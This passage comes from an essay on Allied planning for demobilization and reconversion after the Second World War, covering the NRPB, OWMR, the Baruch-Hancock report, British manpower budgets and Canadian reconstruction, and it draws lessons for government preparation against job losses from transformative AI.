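# Planning for demobilization after 1945 and what it implies for preparing for transformative AI

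## What had to change in 1945, and what governments feared

The Second World War put tens of millions of people into uniform or war work, and when it ended in 1945, the reason for employing them there disappeared within months. Officials in several countries had begun preparing for that moment by 1942. They had to plan both *demobilization*, the release of people from the armed forces and of workers from war production, and *reconversion*, the return of factories, materials and firms to civilian production. Planners measured their planning periods from V-E Day, the victory over Germany in May 1945, and V-J Day, the victory over Japan that August. Many economists expected mass unemployment, but the U.S. unemployment rate peaked at 4.2 percent in the spring of 1946 (Fujita, Ramey and Roded, 2024, *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?*).

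This history is relevant to preparing for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. If it displaces many workers, governments will need staff, laws and money in place before the job losses arrive. The 1940s are a rare case in which governments prepared this way for a shock to two-fifths or more of the workforce, and we know the outcome.

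### The size of the task

At their peak, the US armed forces numbered 12.3 million, and more than 15 million people served at some point between the start of the draft and V-J Day. These counts come from *Postlude to War*, the closing part of the US Bureau of the Budget's history of the war administration. The Bureau estimated that about 45 percent of the labor force was in the services or war production at the height of the war effort.

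Other counts differ because some jobs were only partly war work. A steelworker, for example, might spend half the week on military orders. The historian John Moser puts military-related employment at 25.75 million, or about 40 percent of the labor force, in *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* (2026). The economist Paul Samuelson, in a chapter of *Postwar Economic Problems* (1943), also counted people who depended on military orders only indirectly, and expected the total to be more than half of all workers when the war ended.

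Government spending shifted even faster than people did. Government purchases were almost half of gross domestic product at the peak of the war, and Fujita and colleagues calculate that these purchases fell by 70 percent within a year.

Most war workers also could not go back to an old job in the same trade. Aircraft, shipbuilding and ammunition plants employed 0.7 million people in 1939 and 5.6 million at their wartime peak. Private construction employment fell from about 2.3 million in September 1941 to 0.6 million in December 1944, according to W. S. Woytinsky, an economist at the federal Bureau of Employment Security. Woytinsky (1946), in *Postwar Economic Perspectives*, compared 1944 with a hypothetical full-employment economy in 1950 and found about two million jobs too many in manufacturing and 2.3 million too few in construction.

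The same tables show where the wartime workforce had come from. Between 1940 and 1944 the number of people at work or in uniform rose by 16 million, to 63 million. Falling unemployment accounted for 6.6 million of the increase, and the other 9.4 million were additions to the labor force, many of them women who had been at home and young people who had left school. Woytinsky judged that some 7 million people in the 1944 labor force would not have looked for paid work in normal times. Nobody knew how many of them would leave the labor force once the war ended, so any estimate of postwar unemployment had to include a guess. Factory hours had also lengthened, from 37.5 a week to 45.5, so even workers who kept their jobs stood to lose overtime pay.

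Britain's share was close to the American one. The Ministry of Information's *The War Effort of the United Kingdom* counted 22 million people of working age in the services, full-time civil defence or industry in June 1944. Of these, 5.25 million were in the forces or civil defence and 5.06 million in munitions, together 47 percent. The comparison is rough, because the British munitions group included iron and steel, engineering and chemicals. Three in four manufacturing workers were filling government orders. Only 4 percent were making goods for export, down from about 15 percent in 1938, which was a serious problem because Britain had to pay for imported food.

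Britain's release also sped up quickly. In November 1945, the minister of labour expected the forces, civil defence and munitions to shed 3.7 million people in the second half of the year, two-thirds of them in its last three months, according to Hansard (1945), the record of parliamentary debates. At the end of 1945, the armed forces still held 18.4 percent of the occupied population, compared with 2.4 percent in mid-1939, according to Hansard's *Occupied Population Comparison*. Canada, with about 12 million people, had enlisted more than a million during the war.

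### What people remembered

The stronger fear came from the 1930s. In January 1939, almost ten years after the stock market crash, nine million Americans were unemployed, about one in six of the civilian labor force. By January 1945 the number had fallen to 840,000. War orders and the draft had brought down unemployment that had persisted through a decade of peace, so it was easy to conclude that it would return when the orders stopped.

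A new economic theory supported the same conclusion. Samuelson explained it plainly in his chapter, drawing on the British economist John Maynard Keynes. At full employment, people and firms save a large part of their income, and private investment or government spending has to offset that saving. Otherwise sales fall, employers lay people off, and income keeps falling until the community is too poor to save more than investors want to use. Millions can then remain out of work, and Samuelson saw "no invisible hand" that would restore full employment. The Washington forecasters who later predicted eight million unemployed reasoned in much the same way.

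President Franklin Roosevelt shared the worry. According to Time magazine, he told the National Resources Planning Board (NRPB) that the change to a war economy would be only a twitch compared with the change back. The NRPB, the US planning agency that began postwar work early and that Congress abolished in 1943, had the job of planning a return to peace without depression and unemployment. Others feared for public order. In 1944 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, whom Moser quotes, expected at least 14.5 million people to leave the forces, defense industry and government, and warned of an "epidemic of violence" if they found no work.

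This gloom was not universal. When *Fortune* polled executives in May 1944, more than half expected their own companies to do better after the war than before it, and only 8.5 percent expected them to do worse. In *Unemployment Ahead*, a wartime article in The New Republic, however, Samuelson complained of an optimism that "neither labor, agriculture nor industry" shared. The executives were judging their own firms and Samuelson the whole economy, which may account for some of the difference. The grounds for hope that Samuelson listed and distrusted included the experience of 1918.

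The United States demobilized after the First World War with almost no preparation. Samuelson searched the periodicals of that war and found hardly any discussion of how to keep people employed afterwards. On November 12, 1918, the day after the armistice, officials were canceling contracts by long-distance telephone. Many price and production controls were gone by the end of the year, partly because the businessmen who ran the emergency agencies wanted to get back to their firms. About 4 million soldiers, sailors and marines left the services within twelve months, and there was no unemployment insurance. The National Resources Planning Board's *National Resources Development Report for 1943* (1943) described soldiers being sent off with "$60 in cash and a ticket home". *Buffer Employment*, in The New Republic, proposed jobs that would take men on in bad times and let them go when better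 work appeared, but it came out after the armistice, when the army was already emptying its camps.

For about a year the gamble seemed to have paid off. Factory employment dropped 15 percent between the third quarter of 1918 and the second quarter of 1919, then recovered. Stewart (1944), in *Demobilization of manpower*, a Labor Department study, concluded that workers and employers had feared the worst but that there was little actual distress. Then prices ran away, and bitter strikes broke out in coal, steel, clothing, the telephone service and the railroads. The boom broke in 1920. Factory employment fell 30 percent between March 1920 and July 1921, and more than four million people were out of work, many former soldiers among them. Woytinsky's *Postwar Economic Perspectives* opened, in December 1945, with an article on this episode, and its annual figures show the sequence:

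| Year | Federal spending, year to June ($ billion) | Factory employment (1918 = 100) | Wholesale prices (1918 = 100) | Cost of living (1918 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 12.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1919 | 18.5 | 97 | 106 | 116 |
| 1920 | 6.5 | 98 | 118 | 133 |
| 1921 | 5.5 | 75 | 74 | 119 |
| 1922 | 3.8 | 82 | 74 | 111 |

The NRPB devoted a separate study to how demobilization after the First World War had affected employment and income, *Demobilization. After the war, 1918-20, military and economic demobilization of United States* (Samuelson and Hagen, 1943). The record up to 1920 alone could lead an optimist to conclude that private industry had absorbed the army unaided.

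In the chapter published that same year, Samuelson argued that the optimists had misread the episode. Federal war spending was higher in the months after the armistice than at any time during the fighting, because half-finished projects could not be stopped at once, and the government lent another $2 billion to its allies. This money supported the economy during the first wave of discharges. Businesses then stocked up on goods because prices were rising, which pushed prices up further. Such a boom had to collapse once prices leveled off.

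The figures support only part of this. Federal spending did peak in the year to June 1919. But the economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war output in the last quarter of 1919 was less than a sixth of its level a year before, while nonwar output had risen by 40 percent after adjusting for price changes. His estimates appeared in 1945, too late for Samuelson's chapter. Some of that nonwar output went to Europe on American credit, but civilian demand was still contributing more to the economy by late 1919 than Samuelson allowed.

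Samuelson's other objection was harder to answer. The United States had barely converted its industry in 1917 and 1918, and its own arms production never got properly under way, so it had much less to undo afterward. Samuelson concluded that if the new war ended within six months, and the country again rushed to discharge its soldiers, drop price controls and slash its deficit, the result would be "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" any economy had faced. This warning was conditional, though people often quote it as a failed prophecy. Samuelson thought the government would probably keep some controls, taper off war production and pay people between jobs, but doubted that this would be enough.

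Woytinsky drew a different lesson from the same years, and argued that runaway inflation caused both the strikes and the slump and that the government could have avoided much of the damage by holding prices down during the war and after the armistice. So planners learned from 1918 to fear a boom as well as a depression. Preventing a slump meant keeping spending up, while preventing a repeat of 1919 meant keeping price ceilings and rationing. The NRPB told Congress that plans had to "head off both boom and depression". British officials remembered 1919 for the soldiers' protests over the order in which they were released.

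### The jobs a transition contains

The NRPB's report dealt with the release of men, then plants and contracts, then economic controls, and used the word "demobilization" for all of them. Two more jobs belong with these, since somebody has to estimate what is coming and people need an income while they wait for work. That makes five:

- Foresee. Planners had to estimate output and employment for a peace whose date they did not know. The main instrument was new. Everett Hagen, Samuelson's co-author on the 1918 study, recalled in *Going down to Washington, in civilian garb, to find a wartime job* having to explain gross national product to older economists who found some of the concepts baffling.
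- Release people. For soldiers, the government chooses the order and the pace. War workers leave when their employer's contract ends, whatever the state of the job market.
- Free the factories. A canceled contract leaves a firm's cash tied up in half-made goods, and often leaves government-owned machines standing on the factory floor. Until the government pays and clears the plant, civilian production has to wait.
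- Support incomes. The NRPB suggested a dismissal wage, broader unemployment insurance and public works. It even thought it arguable that running some war plants past the point of military need would waste less than closing them all at once.
- Remove controls. By 1945 US agencies rationed goods, set prices, allocated materials and limited workers' freedom to change jobs. The NRPB wanted limits on making civilian goods to go almost immediately, and price control to stay wherever demand far outran supply.

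The timing of each task affects the others. If soldiers come home before the factories have retooled, the government spends more on income support. Lifting price ceilings before more goods arrive lets people use their wartime savings to bid up the price of whatever is in the shops.

The NRPB also argued for preparing even though no one knew when or how the war would end. It compared its role to that of a general staff drawing up alternative plans, and allowed for a sudden peace as well as for a war that ended in Europe and Asia at different times. Uncertainty, it wrote, was "not a valid excuse for inaction". Political scientists would now call this *anticipatory governance*, which means looking ahead to several possible futures, and building institutions able to act on them, before the change arrives. Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, developed the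 idea for the executive branch. He wanted foresight to feed into actual decisions, agencies to work together, and officials to track results and correct course. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, applied it to new technologies such as nanotechnology, and put more weight on involving the public and on having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers.

*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, which takes staff, information, money, legal authority and working offices. A benefit for unemployed veterans, for example, needs a law and an appropriation, but also a local office where a clerk can check discharge papers and issue payments. The NRPB asked for both the legislation and the administrative organization during the war because it expected there would be no time to create new administrative machinery once the fighting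 stopped.

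## The American planning bodies and the authority they had

Seven official bodies and one large private one worked on the American transition to peace between 1941 and 1945. Some could only advise, while others had powers, most of which they had received for running the war. The NRPB wanted both plans and working offices ready before the fighting stopped. Whether a plan led to a working office depended a good deal on whether the planners, or someone they worked for, could give orders.

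| Body | Work on the transition | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| NRPB | 1941 to August 1943 | None; advised the president |
| War Production Board | From 1943 | Controlled materials and civilian production |
| Senate and House postwar committees | From November 1943 (Senate) and early 1944 (House) | Could hold hearings and propose laws |
| Baruch-Hancock unit | Late 1943 to February 1944 | None of its own; worked for the director of war mobilization |
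| Retraining and Reemployment Administration | From February 1944 | Could draw up programs and coordinate other agencies |
| OWMR | From October 1944 | Could settle disputes between agencies |
| Committee for Economic Development | From 1942 | None over government; its members ran their own firms |

### The National Resources Planning Board

The National Resources Planning Board (NRPB) started in July 1933 as a planning board within the Public Works Administration and moved into the Executive Office of the President in 1939. The historian Patrick Reagan, in *National Resources Planning Board (NRPB)*, describes it as the only national planning agency in US history. Frederic Delano, the president's uncle and a former railroad executive, chaired it, and it had a small staff and a changing group of consultants. It produced reports but had no power over any other agency. Charles Merriam, a political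 scientist who had sat on the Board from the start, counted seventy major reports in *The National Resources Planning Board* (1944).

The Board first estimated the postwar problem in 1941, when a team under Luther Gulick, a professor of government at Columbia University, wrote an 18-page pamphlet called *After Defense—What?* Time reported that the team expected the services to hold 3.5 million people by 1944 and defense industries 23.5 million, so peace in 1945 would leave 27 million needing other work. The total was close to Moser's later count, but the split was badly wrong because the armed forces grew to more than three times the size expected. A government with only 3.5 million soldiers to bring home can concentrate on contracts and factories, but bringing home twelve million also requires ships, discharge centers and a rule for who leaves first.

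In its 1943 report, the National Resources Planning Board went beyond estimates and called on the government to guarantee a job with fair pay to every man released from the forces or the war industries. It aimed at a national income of $100 billion to $125 billion, compared with $76 billion in 1940. It proposed that the government "underwrite" demand by using spending and monetary policy to make up any shortfall in private buying. The Board also listed nine rights, including those to work, medical care, education and rest. Reagan counts Roosevelt's later economic bill of rights among the Board's legacies.

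The Board's most practical work on demobilization came from a conference that Roosevelt authorized in July 1942. Several of its eleven members ran the agencies that would have to carry out demobilization. Lewis Hershey directed the draft and Frank Hines the Veterans' Administration, while others came from the War Department, the War Manpower Commission and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They met informally for a year and agreed on 96 recommendations, which appeared in June 1943. One, according to Time, was to keep each discharged soldier on furlough for three months at base pay, up to $100 a month, plus family allowances. Anyone still without work could then draw unemployment insurance for 26 weeks after registering with the US Employment Service.

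That was much more than the $60 and a train ticket that discharged soldiers got in 1918. The GI Bill of June 1944 went further on benefits, with up to 52 weeks of payments. The American Historical Association's *Will There Be Work for All?* (1944), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers, traced many later proposals back to the 96 recommendations, though the Board that had sponsored them no longer existed by then.

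### Why Congress closed the Board

Parts of Congress had for years wanted to stop funding the Board. In January 1940 Roosevelt heard that the Army Corps of Engineers, which built the country's river and harbor works, was lobbying against the Board's budget. In a memorandum published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, he told the secretary of war to get a written statement from the Corps that it had no objection to the Board. The House gave the Board nothing in its version of that year's budget, but in April it accepted the Senate's figure of $710,000 by 184 votes to 130, according to Voteview's *76th Congress > House > Vote 130*.

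The elections of November 1942 strengthened the Republicans, and by mid-February a congressional committee had voted to abolish the Board. Roosevelt (1943), in *Excerpts from the Press Conference*, defended it as a way to save money. He recalled that in 1933 and 1934 work had begun long after the decision to build, because nobody had prepared the designs. The Board was now preparing designs and specifications so that Congress could later pick projects that would start quickly. It was also studying what to do with villages that munitions plants had turned into industrial centers. Roosevelt did not mind who did this work, and told reporters that Congress could abolish the Board if it set up another organization to take over.

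Congress ruled that out as well. *Making appropriations for the Executive Office and sundry independent executive bureaus* (1943), an act of June 26, abolished the Board from August 31 and gave it $50,000 to wind up its affairs. The act barred other agencies from taking over the Board's functions unless a later law allowed it, and sent the Board's files to the National Archives. It also gave about $2.4 million to the Bureau of the Budget, another part of the president's executive office, so Congress was not attacking the president's staff in general.

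Warren Gibson, who teaches economics at San José State University, reviews the causes in *FDR, Uncle Fred, and the NRPB* (2012), an essay for the free-market foundation FEE. Many members of Congress feared that Roosevelt was leading the country toward socialism, and the Board's popular pamphlets praising planning made this worse. Delano kept his distance from Congress, so the Board had few friends there. Merriam and the Board's director, Charles Eliot, had been feuding for years. By 1942 the president was meeting the Board twice a year instead of monthly. Gibson also guesses that Roosevelt quietly let the Board go, but this fits poorly with the press conference and with Roosevelt's decision to send the Board's two big reports to Congress in March, after the committee vote.

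Gibson reads the closure as a rejection of central planning, and there is a reasonable democratic case for that reading. Voters had just elected a more conservative Congress. The Board wanted the government to guarantee jobs and access to housing, education and health care, and Congress declined to pay for an agency that promoted those aims. Roosevelt conceded that the committee had "a perfect right" to vote as it did. According to Voteview, a week after the act the Senate voted 39 to 33 to drop funding for another New Deal agency, the National Youth Administration.

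The opposing view is that the country gave up state capacity two years before it needed it. No office besides the NRPB had been treating soldiers, factories, price controls, incomes and public works as a single problem, and the act barred anyone from continuing that work. Leon Henderson, the first head of the wartime price-control agency, discussed the government's next big reconversion plan in a radio broadcast in February 1944. He found no sign that its drafters had looked at the NRPB's proposals, according to *Leon Henderson's Analysis of the Baruch Report*, a memorandum to the chairman of the Federal Reserve (Williams 1944).

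Closing the Board did less damage than the wording of the act suggests. According to Merriam, almost all the Board's people moved to important posts elsewhere in government. In January 1944, four months after the Board closed, Roosevelt assigned the Budget Bureau to coordinate a reserve of public works projects, which was close to what the Board had been doing. States and cities were also preparing their own reserves, many of them with wartime tax surpluses.

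Congress remained willing to plan for the transition. It set up its own committees within months, and in October 1944 it gave a presidential office a legal duty to promote reconversion plans. But it had refused an agency that had a broad social program and answered only to Roosevelt. The political scientist Michael Brown, in *State Capacity and Political Choice* (1995), points out that the NRPB's welfare proposals were much like those of the Social Security Board, and more timid on health insurance. Congress kept the Social Security Board, so ideas alone cannot explain the NRPB's fate. Brown quotes an earlier historian's judgment that rivalry between institutions merged with the party fight once Roosevelt's opponents controlled Congress.

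### Planning in secret

The NRPB had published its thinking, but the armed services wanted as little public discussion of reconversion as possible, and many civilian officials agreed. Early in 1944, Cecil Fraser, an assistant dean at Harvard Business School, reported in *The War Adjustment Problem* that officials feared overconfidence. If people heard that Washington was planning for peace, businessmen might turn their attention to civilian products, war output might slacken, and the war might last longer and more people might die. Officials also worried about enemy propaganda, since Germany had already made good use of an American coal strike.

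By late summer 1943, many branches of the Army and Navy had set up sections to study demobilization, and the civilian war agencies were following. Most of this work was highly secret. *Postlude to War* describes small staffs working "unobtrusively" in nearly every organization, and names military officials as prominent opponents of postwar planning.

The fear was reasonable in 1943, with the invasion of France still to come. But the transition was already beginning, partly because war production had gone so well. Once the Army had enough ammunition or tanks, it canceled orders. In December 1943 the government closed four aluminum production lines. Fraser described workers losing jobs in some towns while the services were still short of equipment elsewhere, and also described threats to strike for more war work.

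Secret planning could not settle the questions firms faced, because a manufacturer could not prepare for a rule it did not know, however carefully a committee in Washington had worked it out. Suppose the government had some nylon to spare for stockings. It could hold the nylon back until every stocking maker was free to start, or let a few start at once and build up a lead while their competitors were still on war work. Shops with large stocks of rayon stockings would lose money if customers merely heard a rumor that nylon was coming back.

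The War Production Board (WPB), which allocated materials between military and civilian uses, had authority that the NRPB never had. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, told a Senate hearing that the board had begun to plan for reconversion. His figures gave some reason to think the country would not have to rebuild its civilian economy from nothing. Between 1940 and 1943 war output rose from $2 billion to an estimated $90 billion a year, while nonwar output fell only from $95 billion to $90 billion. Prices had risen, so the real fall was larger, but most war production had still been added to civilian production rather than taken from it.

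The WPB mostly had the power to forbid. Fraser explained that during mobilization the government had two ways to move industry. It offered contracts for weapons, and it banned or limited other uses of scarce materials. In reconversion it could end the contracts and lift the bans, but it would not order civilian goods such as refrigerators. The WPB controlled the bans and the military departments controlled most of the contracts, so releasing steel would do little for a plant that was still fully booked with Army orders. When Nelson tried in 1944 to let some civilian production restart early, the military resisted.

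Congress did more to make the subject public. In 1942 it promised farmers price-support loans for two full years after the war, which *Postlude to War* calls the first significant step on reconversion. In November 1943 the Senate created a Special Committee on Post-War Economic Policy and Planning under Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, and the House set up its own committee early in 1944. The two committees held hearings on contracts, surplus property and industrial reconversion.

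George's committee put business confidence first. It also asked for a reserve of useful public works that the government could start and stop quickly and would use only if necessary. Roosevelt had defended the NRPB for preparing such a reserve. The committees had no executive authority, but they were part of Congress, which by the end of 1944 had passed laws on contract settlement, surplus property and the coordination of reconversion.

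### From the Baruch-Hancock report to OWMR

Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization in May 1943, under the former Supreme Court justice James Byrnes, because no war agency could settle disputes that involved other agencies. That autumn, Byrnes brought in Bernard Baruch, a financier who had directed industrial mobilization in the First World War, and the banker John Hancock to lead the executive branch's study of reconversion.

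Baruch and Hancock published the 116-page *Report on war and post-war adjustment policies* on February 15, 1944. It deals mainly with how the government should pay for canceled contracts, clear its machines out of private plants, and sell what it no longer needed. It says much less about the people who would lose their jobs.

They had no more legal power than the NRPB, but they worked for Byrnes, who did. Some of their recommendations took effect days before the report appeared, when his office approved standard terms for ending supply contracts. Roosevelt began acting on others within four days of publication, and three executive orders soon carried out many of the rest. Baruch's reputation with businessmen must have helped, and so did the narrowness of the task. Almost everyone wanted the government to pay its bills quickly, whereas the NRPB had asked Congress to accept a theory of how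 the economy worked and a long list of social rights.

Henderson thought Baruch and Hancock's pages on contracts were much stronger than their pages on economic policy. They favored lower taxes to encourage new and growing businesses, but did not discuss tax cuts that would let poorer families spend more. They left out severance pay and any expansion of unemployment insurance, and gave labor no place on the industry committees they relied on. Henderson also suspected that they had underestimated how hard it would be to find everyone a job. Unemployment stayed low, which supports Baruch and Hancock on that last point. But they were leaving workers' incomes to chance, and a good outcome in 1946 does not show that they were right to omit measures to protect those incomes.

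Baruch and Hancock proposed an office to plan for returning soldiers and displaced war workers, and Roosevelt created it in February 1944 as the Retraining and Reemployment Administration. Its formal task was to develop programs for absorbing everyone who left the forces or war work, and to coordinate the agencies involved. Its first head was Frank Hines, who had sat on the NRPB's conference and still ran the Veterans' Administration.

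Hines began by setting up a committee in each state, with members from the draft system, the War Manpower Commission and the Veterans' Administration, to organize information centers for veterans. More than 2,700 centers eventually opened, and they succeeded because towns and states were eager to cooperate. Apart from this, *Postlude to War* concludes, the office "accomplished little". Hines recognized how broad the office's assignment was, but the planning it was supposed to do went on mostly in other agencies, which were better equipped for it. Veterans already had an agency for benefits, and unemployed civilians had the state insurance systems and the Employment Service. The new office could bring these agencies together, but on harder questions it had little to add to what they could already do.

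Congress gave the wider effort a statutory basis in October 1944, when it replaced Byrnes's office with OWMR. The new office had to promote reconversion plans across the executive branch, settle disputes between agencies over those plans, and report to Congress every quarter. It set up a committee on which 28 agencies exchanged their plans. It also appointed a deputy director to review cuts in war production and a coordinator to get civilian construction moving. The office pushed agencies to plan by requesting written plans, and it could decide between two agencies when they deadlocked.

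OWMR came closest of all the official bodies to having both foresight and authority, but it was created only ten months before Japan surrendered. It also depended on Congress, which refused to pass the law needed to extend unemployment insurance, and on the military, which determined the size of the war effort. In *The Road to Tokyo and Beyond* (1945), OWMR's report of July 1, the director described frequent meetings with the Joint Chiefs of Staff to release materials and workers as military needs fell. The Joint Chiefs' schedules still called for munitions at nearly $40 billion a year in mid-1946, though the war ended within seven weeks of the report.

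The report included a chapter on what V-J Day would mean, so the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion had thought about the end of the war. But a civilian office could hardly release factories on the assumption that Japan would surrender in August while the generals were ordering supplies for an invasion. The National Resources Planning Board had told Congress two years earlier to allow for a sudden peace, but it could not make anyone do so.

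### The Committee for Economic Development

Businessmen had meanwhile organized their own planning group, the Committee for Economic Development (CED), which was privately funded by its members and chaired by Paul Hoffman, the president of the Studebaker car company. The CED wanted each employer to work out what it would make after the war and how many people it would need, rather than have a national plan. By 1944 it had helped start more than 2,000 local committees, on which over 50,000 business leaders were reportedly active, according to the American Historical Association. Its national headquarters passed information between the committees, and a research division studied how taxes, business practices and union rules affected employment.

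Hoffman gave them a target of 53 to 56 million civilian jobs and output more than 40 percent above that of 1940, which the country would need to avoid serious unemployment. The CED also estimated that 80 percent of civilian workers had jobs in places that had never physically converted to war production, so reconversion would not mean rebuilding the whole economy. A steel mill or clothing factory might depend on military orders, but it could sell to civilians without new machinery.

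In one respect the CED combined forecasting with the power to act better than anyone in Washington, because the person who forecast a company's sales could also order its machines and hire its workers. He could not control whether other companies would hire too, and so whether customers would have money to spend. If every firm planned cautiously, sales would be weak and each firm's caution would prove justified. The CED therefore tried to persuade thousands of firms to expand at the same time. Labor leaders doubted that persuasion would be enough, and the CIO, one of the two big union federations, argued that only the federal government could act for the whole nation.

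Nobody has a good count of how many jobs the local committees created. The firms might have made most of these plans anyway, since customers were waiting for cars and refrigerators. The CED's lasting contribution may have been to make preparation respectable among businessmen who distrusted the NRPB, while officials were still trying to keep it quiet.

### The Employment Act of 1946

After the NRPB was gone, some members of Congress still pursued the public commitment to full employment it had hoped for. In January 1945 Senator James Murray of Montana introduced a bill that declared a right to a job. Under the bill, the president would forecast the country's total spending each year, compare it with the spending needed for full employment, and propose federal action to make up any shortfall. Opponents objected that such forecasts were unreliable and that the bill would commit the government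 to permanent deficits.

The Employment Act, which Truman signed on February 20, 1946, kept the annual review but dropped the guarantee. It made it federal policy to promote "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power". The act required the president to send Congress an economic report each year, created a three-member Council of Economic Advisers to help write it, and set up a joint congressional committee to examine it. Some historians see the act as the start of a consensus on a business-friendly version of Keynes's ideas, but Brown disputes this.

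Reagan lists the Council among the NRPB's legacies. Brown, who has read the files of both bodies, found that both kept presidents informed about the economy and gave them plenty of advice, whether or not they had asked for it. The Council was more secure because it rested on a statute, the Senate confirmed its members, and the joint committee gave Congress a regular part in the work, whereas Delano had kept his distance from Congress. But the Council's job was much smaller. It did not prepare public works or draw up plans for returning soldiers, and it could not tell an agency what to do. OWMR, which could settle disputes between agencies, had no permanent successor. Truman folded it into an Office of Temporary Controls in December 1946.

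## How Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan planned

The NRPB could only advise, whereas Britain, Canada and Australia put cabinet ministers in charge of planning, some of whom were already running the war economy. Each of these governments published a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, that accepted responsibility for employment after the war, and unemployment stayed low in all three countries. Japan surrendered without a plan it could use, and its government expected a third or more of the labor force to lose their jobs. Measured unemployment was far lower than that, but the count missed many people who were living on occasional days of work or black-market trading.

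### Britain

Early in 1941 Winston Churchill's coalition government asked Arthur Greenwood, a Labour minister without a department, to study postwar problems. The work gained status in November 1943, when Lord Woolton, until then the minister of food, became minister of reconstruction with a seat in the War Cabinet. Woolton had only a small office, and the departments that controlled workers, materials and factories kept their powers and did most of the detailed planning.

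British planners' main tool was the manpower budget. By the middle of the war Britain was shorter of people than of money, so the War Cabinet decided how many workers each supply ministry could have and how many recruits each armed service could take. A ministry that lost part of its allocation had to cut production. Ministers could use the budget to shrink the war economy as easily as to expand it, and they were already shrinking it long before victory. According to *The Demobilisation of Industry*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, munitions employment peaked at 5,233,000 in mid-1943. It was 222,000 lower a year later, after ministers had cut the industry's allocation to keep up the strength of the fighting services.

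Officials divided the rest of the run-down into three stages. Stage I would last until the defeat of Germany, Stage II until the defeat of Japan, and full demobilization would come in Stage III. Every allocation depended on when these defeats would come, which nobody knew. In the summer of 1944 departments assumed that Germany would be beaten by June 30, 1945. On September 4 the War Cabinet moved the date up to the end of December 1944. By September 29 Churchill thought that the end of February was more likely, and in October ministers returned to June as the basis for cuts. In January 1945 the chiefs of staff advised that June was the earliest likely date and November 1 the latest, so ammunition factories had to plan for November. Churchill settled on May 31 only at the end of March, and Germany surrendered on May 8.

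Diplomacy also slowed the cuts. Britain was asking Washington to continue Lend-Lease, the program that supplied the Allies with American goods, and large cuts in British war production would have been hard to explain. In September 1944 the Ministry of Aircraft Production's new allocation required it to give up 198,000 workers that year. The ministry delayed part of the reduction, partly for fear that Americans would think Britain was returning early to civilian trade. Churchill did not make civilian production the second priority until February 1945, when he ranked it below defeating Germany and above building up the forces against Japan.

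Stage II lasted three months, and the planning for it was never finished. When Japan surrendered, the supply ministries were still trying to find refrigerators and electric fans for troops in the tropics, and the Allies were still discussing how many British divisions would fight in Japan. The government then told the services to agree to cuts at once, before they had worked out what they would need in peacetime. The supply departments expected to release 1,155,000 of their 2,980,000 workers within eight weeks, though they admitted that the second figure was little more than an intelligent guess. The Admiralty planned to release only 7 percent of its workers, because it had ships to repair and convert, while the Ministry of Supply planned to release 55 percent.

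In February 1946 ministers set a target of 500,000 workers for all munitions production, down from 3.1 million in June 1945. The industry reached it by the end of October. The government had planned to slow the cuts if civilian industry could not absorb workers fast enough, but it did not need to. Instead, the armed forces' continuing need for supplies slowed the cuts.

Unemployment rose by only 182,000 in the second half of 1945, while millions of people were leaving the forces and war work. It rose by another 44,000 in January, usually the worst month of the year. These rises were small even though civilian industry had not fully recovered. Industrial employment at the end of 1945 was still nearly 2 million below its mid-1939 level, but many people were still in the armed forces and many others had stopped looking for work. In *Demobilization*, part of a comparison of wartime labor forces,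 Long (1952) found that the British labor force had lost all its wartime gains by early 1947. Many of those who left factories and mines but kept working had moved into transport, construction, services and shops.

Britain made its long-term promise in the White Paper *Employment Policy* of May 1944. The coalition government accepted "a high and stable level of employment" as one of its primary aims and responsibilities, which no British government had done before. It proposed to steady total spending by timing public investment and by varying workers' and employers' social insurance contributions. It also wanted to steer new industry to the districts that had suffered most in the 1930s, and to keep a small permanent staff of economists to measure trends.

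The coalition warned that during the transition, pockets of unemployment might appear where industry was slow to adapt, spending might outrun supply and push up prices, and factories might start making the wrong goods. It did not list a general slump among the dangers. Expectations for the longer run were gloomier. William Beveridge's 1942 plan for social insurance had allowed for unemployment of about 8.5 percent.

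Two more White Papers followed in the autumn of 1944, one on releasing soldiers and the other on moving civilians between jobs. Lord Nathan, who opened the House of Lords debate on them, said 20 million men and women would have to be redistributed, according to Hansard (1944). Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, planned to release soldiers by age and length of service. Civilians were harder to treat evenly. Married women and older workers could leave war work first, but for everyone else much depended on where they worked. Nathan asked which of five shell factories the government should close if it needed only four. He wanted age and length of service to count for factory workers too, and warned that an industrial army would "demobilize itself" if people had to wait too long.

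Bevin's ministry had the means to carry out much of this because it called people up, ran the employment exchanges and could legally direct workers to particular jobs. But Nathan was right that the plan depended on consent, since no ministry could have kept millions of people at their posts against their will after the war.

### Canada

Canada began with an advisory body much like the NRPB. The Advisory Committee on Reconstruction was set up in 1941 under Cyril James, the principal of McGill University, and had subcommittees on subjects such as housing, farming and public works. The employment subcommittee finished its report in September 1943. The committee's *Post-War Employment Opportunities* (1944) estimated that, in addition to soldiers, more than a million civilian workers would have to change their occupation in some way.

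The subcommittee left total spending to others. It took full employment as the aim and asked how an individual would find a job. A worker in a closing shell plant would need to hear of a vacancy in another province, and might need training before an employer would hire them. The subcommittee therefore wanted the national employment service to list workers' skills and likely vacancies before the war ended. It worried about staffing, because an office that only registered the unemployed and passed on poor jobs would be little use. It also worried that provinces could run rival services, since a 1940 constitutional amendment had allowed Ottawa to reorganize the service on a national basis but did not prevent them from doing so.

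The committee could only make recommendations. In 1944 the government created a Department of Reconstruction under C. D. Howe, an engineer who had run war production since 1940 as minister of munitions and supply. Howe kept that job as well, so unlike anyone in Washington, he was responsible both for canceling war orders and for what the factories did next.

Many Canadians expected the depression to return. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Reconstruction*, Howe was one of the most optimistic members of the cabinet and expected a shortage of goods rather than of buyers. The choice of minister affected the policy. Howe concentrated on getting factories back to civilian production and on reviving construction, which had been weak since 1929, whereas a minister who feared a slump would have concentrated on relief works.

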